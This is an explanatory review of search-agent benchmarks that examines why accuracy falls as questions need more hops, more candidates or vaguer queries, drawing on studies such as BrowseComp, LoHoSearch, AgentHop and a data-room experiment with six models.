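# Why search agents fail more often on harder questions, and how multi-step search differs from vague, exploratory search

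## Search agents, their tests and the two kinds of query

A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. It sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results, writes a new query based on what it found, and repeats this until it gives an answer or runs out of time. OpenAI and Google each offer one called Deep Research. Researchers test search agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Agents do well on simple questions, but their accuracy drops when a question requires several linked searches, has many plausible answers to rule out, draws on many sources, or starts from a vague description. Researchers have proposed several causes for the drop, some in the agents and some in the design of the tests.

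### How the loop works

A language model on its own can draw only on its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, the earlier remedy, software runs one search and pastes the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. In *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026) distinguish search agents from this method by whether at least one decision about what to look up, where to look or when to stop depends on what the system has already found. They divide the agent's cycle into planning, querying, retrieving, integrating, verifying and stopping, and note that one model may carry out all these functions in a single stream of text.

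Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, describe a concrete version, an agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Each round has three parts. The model writes a short thought, issues an action, and receives an observation. Two of the possible actions are tools. "Search" returns ten titles with snippets and addresses for each query, and "visit" opens a page and returns a summary of it, written to suit a goal that the model has stated. After several rounds the record looks like this:

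(thought₀, action₀, observation₀, thought₁, action₁, observation₁, …)

The model picks its next thought and action from the whole record so far. The remaining action, giving a final answer, ends the loop, so the model controls when the search stops. It can stop too early, with too little evidence, or keep searching until the record no longer fits in its memory.

Suppose a search agent is asked where the architect of Helsinki's central railway station was born. It searches for the station, opens a page, and finds the name Eliel Saarinen. It then searches for Saarinen and finds Rantasalmi. This takes two hops, where a hop is one look-up whose result the agent needs before it can make the next. The number of searches can differ from the number of hops. The agent may have to reword a poorly worded query five times to complete a single hop, and a model that remembers Saarinen from its training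 can skip the first hop.

### Retrievers, budgets and scores

The retriever is the component that ranks documents for a query. On the open web it is a commercial search engine, which crawls pages, indexes them, and orders them by estimated relevance and importance (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*). Google's PageRank, for instance, scored a page partly by the links it received from other well-linked pages. The web changes daily and the ranking formulas are secret, so some researchers use a fixed collection of documents and their own retriever instead. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this for 830 questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard search questions, with a collection of about 100,000 documents. It compared BM25, an older method, with retrievers based on embedding models. BM25 scores a document by the words it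 shares with the query, giving rarer words more weight. An embedding model turns the query and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can match "physician" with a page that contains only "doctor". The agents received five documents per search and, to save cost, only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one), although the average document was more than 5,000 words long.

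Human annotators had marked which documents in the collection held the evidence for each question, about six on average. Their labels make it possible to measure recall, the share of the needed documents that the agent finds. An agent that finds three out of six has a recall of 50%. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't always rise and fall with recall, because an agent may find every needed document and misread them, or find only one and guess correctly.

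Every score is also measured under a search budget, which limits the searches, tokens or minutes an agent may spend on a question. Li and colleagues allowed at most 30 tool calls. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark built on recent facts, allowed 250 steps and 256,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that reasoning and searching use the same token allowance, so an agent that reads more has fewer tokens left to reason about what it has read. Poudel and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare systems at equal budgets or to plot quality against cost, but many published comparisons do neither.

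An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If an agent had a 20% chance on every question and its attempts were independent, its pass@1 would be 20% and its pass@4 would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real attempts are far from independent, because an agent that fails a question once tends to fail it again. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 60.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly on an average attempt and 73% at least once in four attempts. Independent attempts with a 60.4% chance on every question would have given more than 97%. Even with this smaller gain, comparing one system's pass@4 with another's pass@1 gives the first system an unfair advantage.

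Another language model usually grades the agent's final answer. Given the question and the reference answer, it judges whether the two answers agree. Exact string matching would reject "3 May 1968" if the reference answer were "May 3, 1968". Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. This method suits short factual answers, which leave little to dispute, but is harder to apply when the answer is a whole web page.

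### BrowseComp

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025, and much of the later work on search agents either uses it or responds to it. For each of its 1,266 questions, a writer first chose an answer, such as a person, a place or a thing, then gathered properties that together would fit only that answer, and turned them into a question. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) reproduces one about a short-lived television series of the 1990s. Its cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for over three decades. A searcher can check a proposed title by looking up a few actors, but finding the title is harder because the question gives no names to search for and the series could be from any year of that decade.

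OpenAI's writers aimed for this gap between finding and checking, and tested their questions for it. According to the summary in *LakeQA* (2026), a writer ran up to five simple searches to confirm that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that leading models failed on the question. If another person could solve it within ten minutes, the writer added further conditions. The resulting questions are denser than those in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark on which agents must compile complete lists of answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted the questions of several benchmarks into graphs of entities and attributes, and counted an average of 8.85 nodes per question in BrowseComp and 5.83 in DeepSearchQA.

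A writer who starts from the answer and works backwards to the question knows that the answer fits the clues, but has not checked everything else that might fit them. Li and colleagues, who generated training questions with deliberately blurred clues, found that some of these questions had no single definite answer, and they see the same problem in BrowseComp. An agent can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that meets every condition.

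The first scores were very low, with one exception. Li and colleagues report the percentages below in their July 2025 paper; the browsing scores for GPT-4o and Deep Research are OpenAI's own.

| System | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| o4-mini | 6.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | – | 51.5 |

A search tool barely improved GPT-4o's score. It helped o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, much more, and OpenAI had built Deep Research specifically for long searches. Lack of web access was evidently not the main obstacle. Scores were also low partly because the question writers had kept only questions that OpenAI's existing models, including an early version of Deep Research, failed to answer. GPT-4o's 1.9% therefore mostly confirms that this filter worked and is weak evidence about hard web questions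 in general. By May 2026, the eleven models in *LiveBrowseComp* scored between 51% and 77% on the same benchmark.

A small experiment by Allabadi and colleagues gives some evidence of what the loop contributes. They tested Open Deep Research, an open-source system that wrote one query, opened the top-ranked page and answered from it. It solved none of 60 BrowseComp questions. They then changed it to split the question into parts, search for each part in turn, add new sub-questions as evidence came in, and give its answer in a fixed structure. The revised system solved six questions (10%). That is a small number, and several things changed at once, but the improvement is consistent with the table.

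People find these questions hard too. For *LiveBrowseComp*, annotators tried BrowseComp questions using only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30%. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on their own benchmark, which imitates BrowseComp with newer facts. Six people tried 100 questions each, with two hours per question and no AI help, and solved 22%. Specialists or more persistent searchers might do better, but the results show that most people can fail to answer a sound question even after hours of searching.

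### Complex reasoning search and fuzzy exploratory search

BrowseComp and its descendants test one style of searching. Yumeng Wang of Tsinghua University and three co-authors at the University of Hong Kong argue in *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) that these tests leave out a style that ordinary users need more, and they name both styles.

They define complex reasoning search as search that starts from an explicit, highly structured query. The query usually takes several hops to answer, key information is masked (a general word such as "someone" stands in for a name), and there is a single correct answer. An invented example is *What was the name of the ferry that served the island where a clockmaker turned engineer built his last lighthouse?* The agent has to identify the engineer, then the lighthouse, then the island, and finally the name of the ferry.

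Fuzzy exploratory search starts from a vague, many-sided query rather than a precise question. The agent must find the page that best fits the user's implicit criteria. Another invented example is the query *Find an article that mentions that someone restored an old lighthouse, that bad weather held up the work, and that local people paid for part of it.* Very few of the thousands of pages that match any one of these details match all three. The agent has to return the page but need not identify the restorer. Wang and colleagues insist on a single page because statements from different articles might concern different lighthouses.

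*Needle in the Web* reports that agents which succeed at multi-step queries still struggle with vague, exploratory ones. Reading this as a fact about agents assumes that these are two different kinds of search, which is open to doubt. Both can involve masking, and both can require the searcher to satisfy several conditions together. The television question has three clues about three actors, which a searcher can take in any order, so in that respect it resembles the lighthouse article more than the ferry. The paper's motivating cases also differ among themselves. One is a user who wants to learn about SpaceX's rockets and refines the request as results come in, which is exploratory search in the usual sense. Another is a reader trying to recover an article that they skimmed some time ago. This is instead known-item search, in which the searcher looks for one particular thing that they know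 exists but cannot name.

Wang and colleagues treat BrowseComp as the model of explicit, structured search, while Li and colleagues treat it as an example of vague search. Li and colleagues sort questions into three levels by how uncertain the searcher is at the start and how hard that uncertainty is to reduce. Ordinary multi-hop questions, which have a clear path from one entity to the next, are at level two. BrowseComp is at level three, among questions with blurred clues and no path laid out in advance.

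The distinction between the two kinds of query is best treated as an untested proposal. They differ in wording, number of hops, form of answer (a fact or a page) and grading, among other things, and any of these could explain a lower score on one kind. A clean test would give the same agents the same documents and budget, ask for the same form of answer, and change only how vague the query is.

### Four possible sources of difficulty

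A question may be hard because answering it takes many hops. Each hop is another chance to fail, and a wrong name at the second hop spoils everything after it. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions graded by number of hops, shows accuracy falling steadily as hops increase for every system tested. A question may also be hard because many things satisfy a clue and telling them apart takes a lot of work. Even a two-hop question can be very hard if the first hop leaves four hundred people to check.

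Some questions are hard because the answer combines many facts spread over many pages, even when each fact is easy to find. Others are hard because the query is so vague that the agent has no distinctive word to search for and no sure way to recognise the right page.

Real questions mix these. When a BrowseComp writer added a condition so that a person couldn't solve the question within ten minutes, it could lengthen the chain and give the agent one more fact to check, but also leave fewer answers that fit. A single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark cannot separate those effects.

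## How errors accumulate over a chain of look-ups

An agent that picks the wrong architect for the railway station will then look up the wrong birthplace. The simplest explanation for a decline like the one in *MedBrowseComp* is that each look-up adds another chance of failure.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a question takes n hops, and the agent gets each hop right with probability p, whatever happened at the others. It answers correctly only if every hop succeeds, so its chance of a correct answer is

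p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that gets each hop right 90% of the time answers a five-hop question correctly with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it gets about two in five of these questions wrong.

| Success per hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

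Under this model, each extra hop removes the same fraction of the remaining accuracy, so accuracy falls fastest at the start. At 90% per hop, the second hop lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points and the fifth by about 6.6. Because p is the n-th root of the accuracy after n hops, the score at any one length determines the scores at all the others, which makes the model easy to test.

Researchers were studying such chains before search agents existed. In 2022, Harsh Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions made by joining single-hop ones. That year, Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for cases where a model answers every sub-question correctly but still gets the combined question wrong.

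### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that every hop is necessary, that all hops are equally hard, that failures are independent, and that the agent cannot recover from a failed hop. Real searches violate all four assumptions, and some of these violations raise accuracy while others lower it.

Retries help a great deal if the agent notices its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of single attempts would finish 17% of five-hop chains. If it can retry each failed hop once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per hop rises to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and it would finish 62% of the chains.

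A second attempt seldom has the same chance as the first, though, because a failed search is some evidence that the information isn't there. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a theoretical paper on when an agent should stop searching its records and ask a person, works this out with Bayes' rule. Let r be the probability that the records contain the information, and a the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

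q(k) = r·a·(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − r + r·(1 − a)ᵏ)

With r at 80% and a at 50%, the first search succeeds 40% of the time. The next search's chance of success falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, and the hop's overall chance of success can't exceed 80% however many times the agent retries. The formula assumes that each new search is as good as the last. Agents that merely reword a query probably do worse than the formula predicts. In tests on document collections, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found a strong correlation between accuracy and how much an agent changed its query after a failure.

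Retrying also doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice the error. An agent can easily tell that a search has failed when it returns nothing, but not when it returns a plausible but wrong architect. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studied failed runs by eight agents and found that they rarely stopped after going wrong, which wasted nearly half of their computing.

It is harder to establish whether one failure makes the next more likely. *QREF* (2026) compared 300 search runs by whether they contained an ineffective batch of queries. The final answer was correct in 26.8% of the 41 runs without such a batch, compared with 6.2% of the 259 runs with at least one. Bad results may have misled the agent in later searches, or difficult questions may have caused both the ineffective queries and the wrong answers. The timing somewhat supports the second explanation. Ineffective batches accumulated at a roughly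 steady rate in both successful and unsuccessful runs, and the two groups already differed in the first round of searching, before any earlier results could have affected the search.

Measured accuracy falls more slowly than pⁿ when some questions have easier hops than others. If half the questions have hops the agent always gets right, and half have hops it gets right 80% of the time, the average per hop is 90%. But accuracy at five hops is 66% rather than 59%, because the agent still gets all the easy questions right. Shortcuts also slow the decline, as when an agent remembers an intermediate fact, or guesses the answer and searches only to confirm it. A decline steeper than pⁿ needs another explanation, such as harder hops in longer questions.

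### Six models in a data room

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports a fairly direct test. Agents searched a "data room", a folder of financial documents of the sort an analyst reads before an investment. Sánchez wrote the documents for the test, including credit memos, committee minutes and fund mandates, so the source of every fact was known. The agents had no web search engine and used ordinary command-line tools to list, search and read the files.

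Each of the 41 questions had a declared number of hops: eight had two, nine had three, seventeen had four and seven had five. One four-hop question starts from a company under sanctions. The agent must find the trading partner that the company owns, then the collateral involved, then the analyst who covers it. Six leading models attempted every question three times with a folder that held only the documents needed for the answer (the clean condition) and three times with a folder that held the whole collection (the buried condition).

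| Model | Condition | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | clean | 100 | 92.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |
| | buried | 100 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | clean | 100 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 66.7 |
| | buried | 100 | 81.5 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | clean | 100 | 96.3 | 82.3 | 85.7 |
| | buried | 95.8 | 88.9 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | clean | 100 | 96.3 | 84.3 | 66.7 |
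| | buried | 95.8 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | clean | 100 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 57.1 |
| | buried | 91.7 | 70.4 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | clean | 100 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 55.0 |
| | buried | 100 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 47.6 |

Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, with a few small reversals. Averaged over the six models, the clean scores fall from 100% to 92.5%, 84% and then 66%, and the buried scores fall from 97% to 80%, 70% and then 57%.

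The formula pⁿ fits the drop in accuracy poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7% at five hops. The fifth root of 0.667 is about 0.92, so pⁿ predicts 85% at two hops, 78% at three and 72% at four. Sol's clean scores were 100%, 93% and 76%. It lost no accuracy at two hops, then lost it faster than a constant success rate per hop allows. Average clean accuracy across all six models also fell faster on longer chains. In relative terms, it dropped 7.5% from two hops to three and more than 20% from four to five. Sol's scores in the buried condition were much closer to the prediction, at 78%, 75% and 67% for three, four and five hops. Only its 100% at two hops was far from the predicted value.

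Even that perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from only eight questions. If three attempts at the same question always had the same result, an agent with a true success rate of 85% would get all eight right 27% of the time. All six models scored 100% on the clean two-hop questions, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so they aren't six independent tests.

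The most likely reason for the late drop is that the five-hop questions are hard in ways other than the number of hops. One asks for a firm's total exposure to a single issuer, which means finding every relevant position, leaving out those already sold and adding up the rest. An agent can follow each link correctly and still miss a position. The hop counts are also uncertain, because they come from the design of the questions and Sánchez does not claim that no shorter route exists. None of the 41 prompts spelled out its steps, which would have turned the chain into a list of instructions. However, an unverified reconstruction of the chains in the appendix gives one five-hop item only two stages.

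A side experiment with pictures of charts shows that other factors can outweigh the number of hops. Five of the six models tested scored 100% on one-hop questions and between 91% and 96% on two-hop ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6% on one-hop questions and 92.6% on two-hop ones. No per-hop success rate p can make accuracy rise with an extra hop, so the one-hop questions must have been difficult for Gemini for some reason unrelated to the length of the chain.

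### What noise adds to the chain

Burying the evidence lowered overall accuracy by between 4 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 18 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The average loss was about 3 points at two hops, 13 at three, 14 at four and 9 at five. If noise makes every hop slightly less reliable, the loss should start small and grow with the number of hops, as it does up to four. The smaller loss at five hops may be due to chance, since there were only seven questions of that length.

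The cost rose much more than the error rate. The models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls in the full folder. For five of them, each correct answer cost 4.7 to 7 times as much. Sol's cost per correct answer rose from 5.5 cents to 37 cents. Muse Spark's was already high in the clean condition and rose to only 1.6 times as much.

Search budgets also affected the scores. Fable 5 used up its budget on 55% of buried attempts and had to answer with what it had. It was right on 72% of those attempts, compared with 87% when it answered before running out. Sol ran out on a fifth of its attempts and was right on 44% of those, compared with 88% of the rest. The other four models almost never ran out, but they gave more wrong answers while they still had budget left. Some of the errors that seem to accumulate along the chain therefore come from agents running out of budget partway through. The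 experiment can't separate this effect from failures to find a document or use it properly, because having more documents in the folder affects all three.

The measurements are coarse. There are only seven five-hop questions, with three attempts at each, so a model that always fails one of them loses 14 points. The grader marks an answer correct only if it contains the reference text or a listed variant, so it can reject "$8.4M" where the reference is "$8.4 million". A more tolerant version changed 46 attempts on ten questions from wrong to right. Sánchez also found two defective questions that contradicted their own source documents, and a third whose reference answer required a detail the question never asked for. With the two defective questions removed, the loss from burying is clearly distinguishable from chance for two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, down from four. The scores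 by hop length still use the original grader and all 41 questions. The broad decline is probably real, because every model shows it in both conditions, but better grading could well change the exact curve.

### Scientific databases

Other researchers have found little or no effect of depth. For *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 103 research tasks of four kinds. In 32 tasks the agent identifies a paper from a vague description, in 14 it supplies missing references, and in 18 it fills in a comparison table from many papers. In the remaining 39, which have hop lengths, it works through scientific databases.

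To write a database task, an expert started from the record containing the answer and replaced names with descriptions taken from linked records. A solver has to follow the links back. One task gives a drug's chemical formula and its use against sore throats, and the solver must find the drug's target protein, which is 604 amino acids long. The team kept only tasks that annotators with a search engine couldn't solve in ten minutes, and discarded any with more than one valid answer.

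The published percentages imply nine tasks with two hops, ten with three, eight each with four and five, and four with six. These are the scores of the systems that could search, and of people:

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 44.4 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 62.5 | 25.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.3 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 22.2 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
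| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 44.4 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 11.1 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with search | 22.2 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| People | 66.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of hops is not correlated with difficulty for agents, and they attribute this to guessing and verifying. The data do not support so firm a conclusion. A single task changes a score by 10 to 25 percentage points, and every 25% in the last column is one correct answer out of four. Across the six searching systems combined, accuracy still declines, though irregularly, from 32% at two or three hops (36 correct answers out of 114) to 19% at four to six (23 out of 120). Gemini Deep Research's results are also inconsistent. Its scores by length add up to nine correct tasks, but its headline accuracy of 35.9% on the same 39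 tasks corresponds to fourteen.

The ten-minute rule probably hides part of any effect of chain length, because the short tasks that pass it are harder per hop than the long ones. A two-hop task must have unusually hard hops to pass, while a six-hop task could pass on length alone.

People's scores, by contrast, follow pⁿ closely. With p at 0.82, the formula gives 67%, 55%, 45%, 37% and 30%, all within six points of their actual scores. The samples are just as small, so the close fit could be luck. But the difference would make sense if people worked through the links one at a time, as the task writers intended, and agents often did not.

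### Deep pages on official websites

*Sodium* (Hu and Yang, 2026) measures depth by how far down a website the needed page lies. In its 105 tasks, an agent must fill in a total of 2,149 table cells with the kind of data that researchers collected from official sites for published studies. To find household data from Italy's statistics institute, an agent has to choose one of 20 categories on the data portal, then one of 10 subcategories, then one of 22 datasets.

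Hu and Yang compared six existing agents with their own, SodiumAgent, all running on GPT-5. SodiumAgent filled 91% of an average table correctly, against 46% for the best of the others, and its accuracy stayed stable at every page depth. The others' accuracy dipped at depth three, recovered to a peak around depth five and fell again from depth six onwards. Hu and Yang explain the recovery by saying that deep pages tend to cover narrow subjects, so agents can read them correctly more easily once they reach them.

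SodiumAgent's flat curve is best explained by its search method. On each page it keeps up to ten promising links and follows the most promising first. If it picks a wrong link, it wastes a page visit, but the right link may still be in the queue, so one failed step does not necessarily ruin the chain.

SodiumAgent also seldom starts from the home page, doing so for only 104 cells. It filled 72% of the cells from pages it had already found for a neighbouring cell, and for another 23% it started from a saved route. Without this memory of pages and routes, accuracy fell to 84% and varied more with depth, and the average cost of a cell rose from 41 cents to $1.36.

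Page depth is a loose measure of hops, because an agent can see from menus and headings where each link leads, while a searcher with a masked clue has no such guidance. Distance within documents seems to matter even less. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* found that the number of pages between two pieces of evidence did not affect multi-hop performance, but that agents had trouble when the pieces differed in meaning.

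### Following citations

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) varied depth and the number of sources separately, on a much larger set of questions. The agent receives a computer-science paper, a question about related research, and four possible answers. The evidence is in one or two other papers, which the agent must reach through citations. At depth one, the starting paper cites them directly. At depth two, the agent must go through an intermediate paper. The agent is limited to 20 turns, 200,000 tokens, and 30 points for tool use, and reading a section uses five of those points.

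Nineteen models answered all 1,011 questions. The scores for three of them, broken down by question type, are:

| Model | One source, depth 1 | One source, depth 2 | Two sources, depth 1 | Two sources, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 94.4 | 78.0 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73.3 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.2 | 56.3 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| *Number of questions* | *90* | *478* | *396* | *47* |

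When the answer is in one paper, the extra step lowers each model's score by 16 to 20 points. When it is in two papers, the drop is 2 to 8 points. These drops don't fit a constant success rate per hop, which would lower scores by a similar fraction in both cases. However, the last column has only 47 questions, with margins of error of roughly 9 to 14 points, so the true drops there might be larger. The order is more regular across all nineteen models. At least 13 models answered correctly on 59% of the easiest questions, which have one source at depth one, but on only 21% of questions with two sources at depth two.

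Memory and guessing raise all these scores. Without any tools, GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% of the questions correctly, about twice the rate of random choice, so it needed fewer look-ups for some questions than they were designed to require.

After reading a section of a paper that didn't contain the answer, agents went straight to a correct paper at most 7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 usually wrote itself a note next, while two of the weakest models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, submitted an answer in more than 60% of cases. Accuracy was 21 points lower on average when agents answered within three actions of reading such a section.

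The 7% understates how often agents recover, because an agent normally has to look up another paper and list its sections before reading it. GPT-5.3 Codex read sections of wrong papers 1,559 times over the 1,011 questions and still answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. The formula pⁿ holds exactly only if every mistake leads to a wrong answer, and many of the agent's mistakes evidently did not.

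## How the number of candidates makes a question hard

A two-hop question whose first clue fits hundreds of people can take more work than a ten-hop chain with only one possible result at each hop. A clue's candidate space is the set of things that satisfy the clue and that the searcher must tell apart. Several groups of researchers argue that the size of this space matters more to a question's difficulty than the number of hops.

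### Levels of uncertainty

Li and colleagues gave an early version of this view in July 2025, when they sorted questions into three levels. At level one, the model can answer from memory or with a single search. Level two consists of ordinary multi-hop questions. At level three, where they place BrowseComp, the agent has no path to follow and must propose possibilities and rule them out.

The researchers generated level-three questions to train their own agent. They took a rare entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and followed links at random to build a network of related people, places and things. They then wrote a question about one part of the network and blurred its details, which increased the number of candidates without adding a hop. For example, an exact date became "in the early 2010s", a founder's name became an initial, and a market share became "less than 1%".

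One question from Li and colleagues concerns a late antique writer of a Christian hymn who died around the middle of the fifth century. The agent must name a scientific chronology that ends in the year he died. The answer is a tree-ring record covering the years 300 to 450. The question takes only two hops, but neither clue contains a distinctive name to search for. Li and colleagues report that people could not solve questions of this kind within two hours.

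With the same browsing tools, o4-mini answered 47.3% of these questions and 90.2% of the questions used to train an earlier agent, WebDancer. DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.9% and 84.4%, respectively. More than half of the recorded solutions to the WebDancer questions took only two tool calls. These gaps fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Li and colleagues never counted the candidates, and some of their questions have more than one valid answer.

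### Counting candidates in Wikipedia

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, did count them. Their benchmark, published in June 2026 by the Chinese company Meituan, has 544 questions built from English Wikipedia. They treat the encyclopedia as a network of 7.6 million pages and 265 million links, in which each page has a type, such as album, person or lighthouse. For a link from page A to page B, they define the search space as

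S(A → B) = {e : e has the same type as A, and e links to B}

If A is a lighthouse and B is the engineer who built it, the search space contains every lighthouse whose page links to the engineer's page, which might be forty candidates.

This count is only an estimate. A lighthouse's page may link to the engineer for some other reason, and a lighthouse without a page isn't counted. The formula also applies only when the searcher knows who B is. The questions hide B's name too, so an agent often faces more candidates than the formula gives.

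A program assembles the questions in two shapes. In the 282 tree questions, three clues connect the answer to three hidden things, and one or two further clues describe each hidden thing. Each link must leave at least four candidates. Any two of the three main clues must leave more than one possible answer, and all three together must leave exactly one. Here is an invented case that meets these rules:

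| Clue | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, e, f |
| 3 | a, c, e, g |

Clues 1 and 2 leave a and b, clues 1 and 3 leave a and c, and clues 2 and 3 leave a and e. It takes all three clues to single out a, so an agent that ignores one can't be sure of its answer. The clues to each hidden thing must also leave at least two possibilities. The program rejects a tree if one of the false possibilities, combined with the other hidden things, would single out an answer.

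The 262 graph questions are denser than the trees. Each has ten things with an average of 12.5 links among them, while a tree averages 7.9 things and 6.9 links. The program starts from the answer and keeps adding the thing with the most links to those already chosen, favouring links with large search spaces. The finished graph contains loops, so an agent can't split the question into parts and solve them separately. To check that the answer is unique, the program searches the whole network for another set of things with the same types and links, and keeps the question only if it finds none.

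DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, then describes every link without naming anything. One finished tree question asks for an album that includes singles from a record by a group formed on a television talent show, a song by a writer who shares a name with an award winner, and tracks by a producer who studied social work. The question describes even social work indirectly, by its three traditional methods. The answer is *The Best of No Angels*.

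Zhao and colleagues had several search agents attempt every question and dropped a question if any agent found another valid answer. They also ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 several times on each question and removed the ones it repeatedly answered correctly. Human annotators then reviewed the rest and discarded 2.2%.

The annotators confirmed that 70.8% of the questions had only one answer. For the other 29.2%, about 159 questions, they found no alternative but could not rule one out. The program's check can't rule out other answers either, because it covers only Wikipedia pages and links, and a rewritten clue may fit more things than the original link did.

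### Scores on LoHoSearch

Zhao and colleagues gave eleven models a search engine, a page reader and up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 34.74%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 15.99%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 2.29%, although it averaged 60.4% on BrowseComp in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments. Doubtful questions can't account for results this low, because GPT-5.5 solved at most 49% of the questions with a confirmed answer.

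The most direct comparison with BrowseComp uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered 58.84% of BrowseComp questions and 10.02% of these. Its successful runs averaged 61 tool calls on these questions and 35 on BrowseComp. Techniques for managing a full memory raised its score by at most 6.8 points, about half as much as on BrowseComp.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to larger search spaces and more conditions that the agent must satisfy together. They found that the links in their questions have larger search spaces than those in BrowseComp, even when the hidden things are equally well known. But the hidden things in *LoHoSearch* are also more obscure on average, so a model is less likely to guess them from memory. The scores also depend on the filter, which removed questions that one DeepSeek model could solve. This probably lowered the scores of other DeepSeek models most, a risk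 that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore shows that the new questions are much harder, but not how much of the difference comes from the number of candidates.

The evidence that loops add difficulty is even weaker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 8.01% on graph questions and 11.89% on tree questions, or about 21 correct answers out of 262 and 34 out of 282. If the two shapes were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. Graph questions also involve more things and more links, and either could lower the score even if loops had no effect.

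The same model's score rose from 9.3% with one attempt at each question to 38.3% when one correct answer in sixteen attempts was enough. If each attempt had independently had a 9.3% chance of success on every question, the score would have reached 79%, so some questions were far harder for the model than others. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence, it scored 24.6%. On roughly a third of the questions it solved at least once, it was more confident in a wrong answer than in a correct one.

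### Conditions that no search engine can use

The clues in *LoHoSearch* still carry meaning, so a good query can remove many candidates at once. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a benchmark that makes this impossible. It relies on MD5, a hash function that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to work back from the string to the text.

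One question gives the hash of a model's name and asks which of the models Google has published on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, has that name. An agent can test any name instantly, but searching for the hash is useless, so it has to collect the names and test them. If the condition were a release year instead, a search engine could filter out most of the models.

The method also solves a grading problem. When a benchmark asks for every song by some artist, human annotators may miss a few, and an agent that finds those songs loses marks. With a hash, the grader needs only the answer that matches.

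Wu and colleagues also offer a formula for the difficulty. Suppose a list has N items, k of which are targets, and the agent inspects T items chosen at random. Its chance of finding all k targets is

T/N × (T − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (T − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

When k is small compared with T, this is close to (T/N)ᵏ.

If an agent inspects 50 items from a list of 200, its chance of finding a single target is 50/200, or 25%, by both the exact and approximate formulas. With two targets, the exact chance of finding both is 50/200 × 49/199, or 6.16%, and the approximation gives 0.25², or 6.25%. The exact figure is slightly lower because finding the first target uses up one of the 50 inspections.

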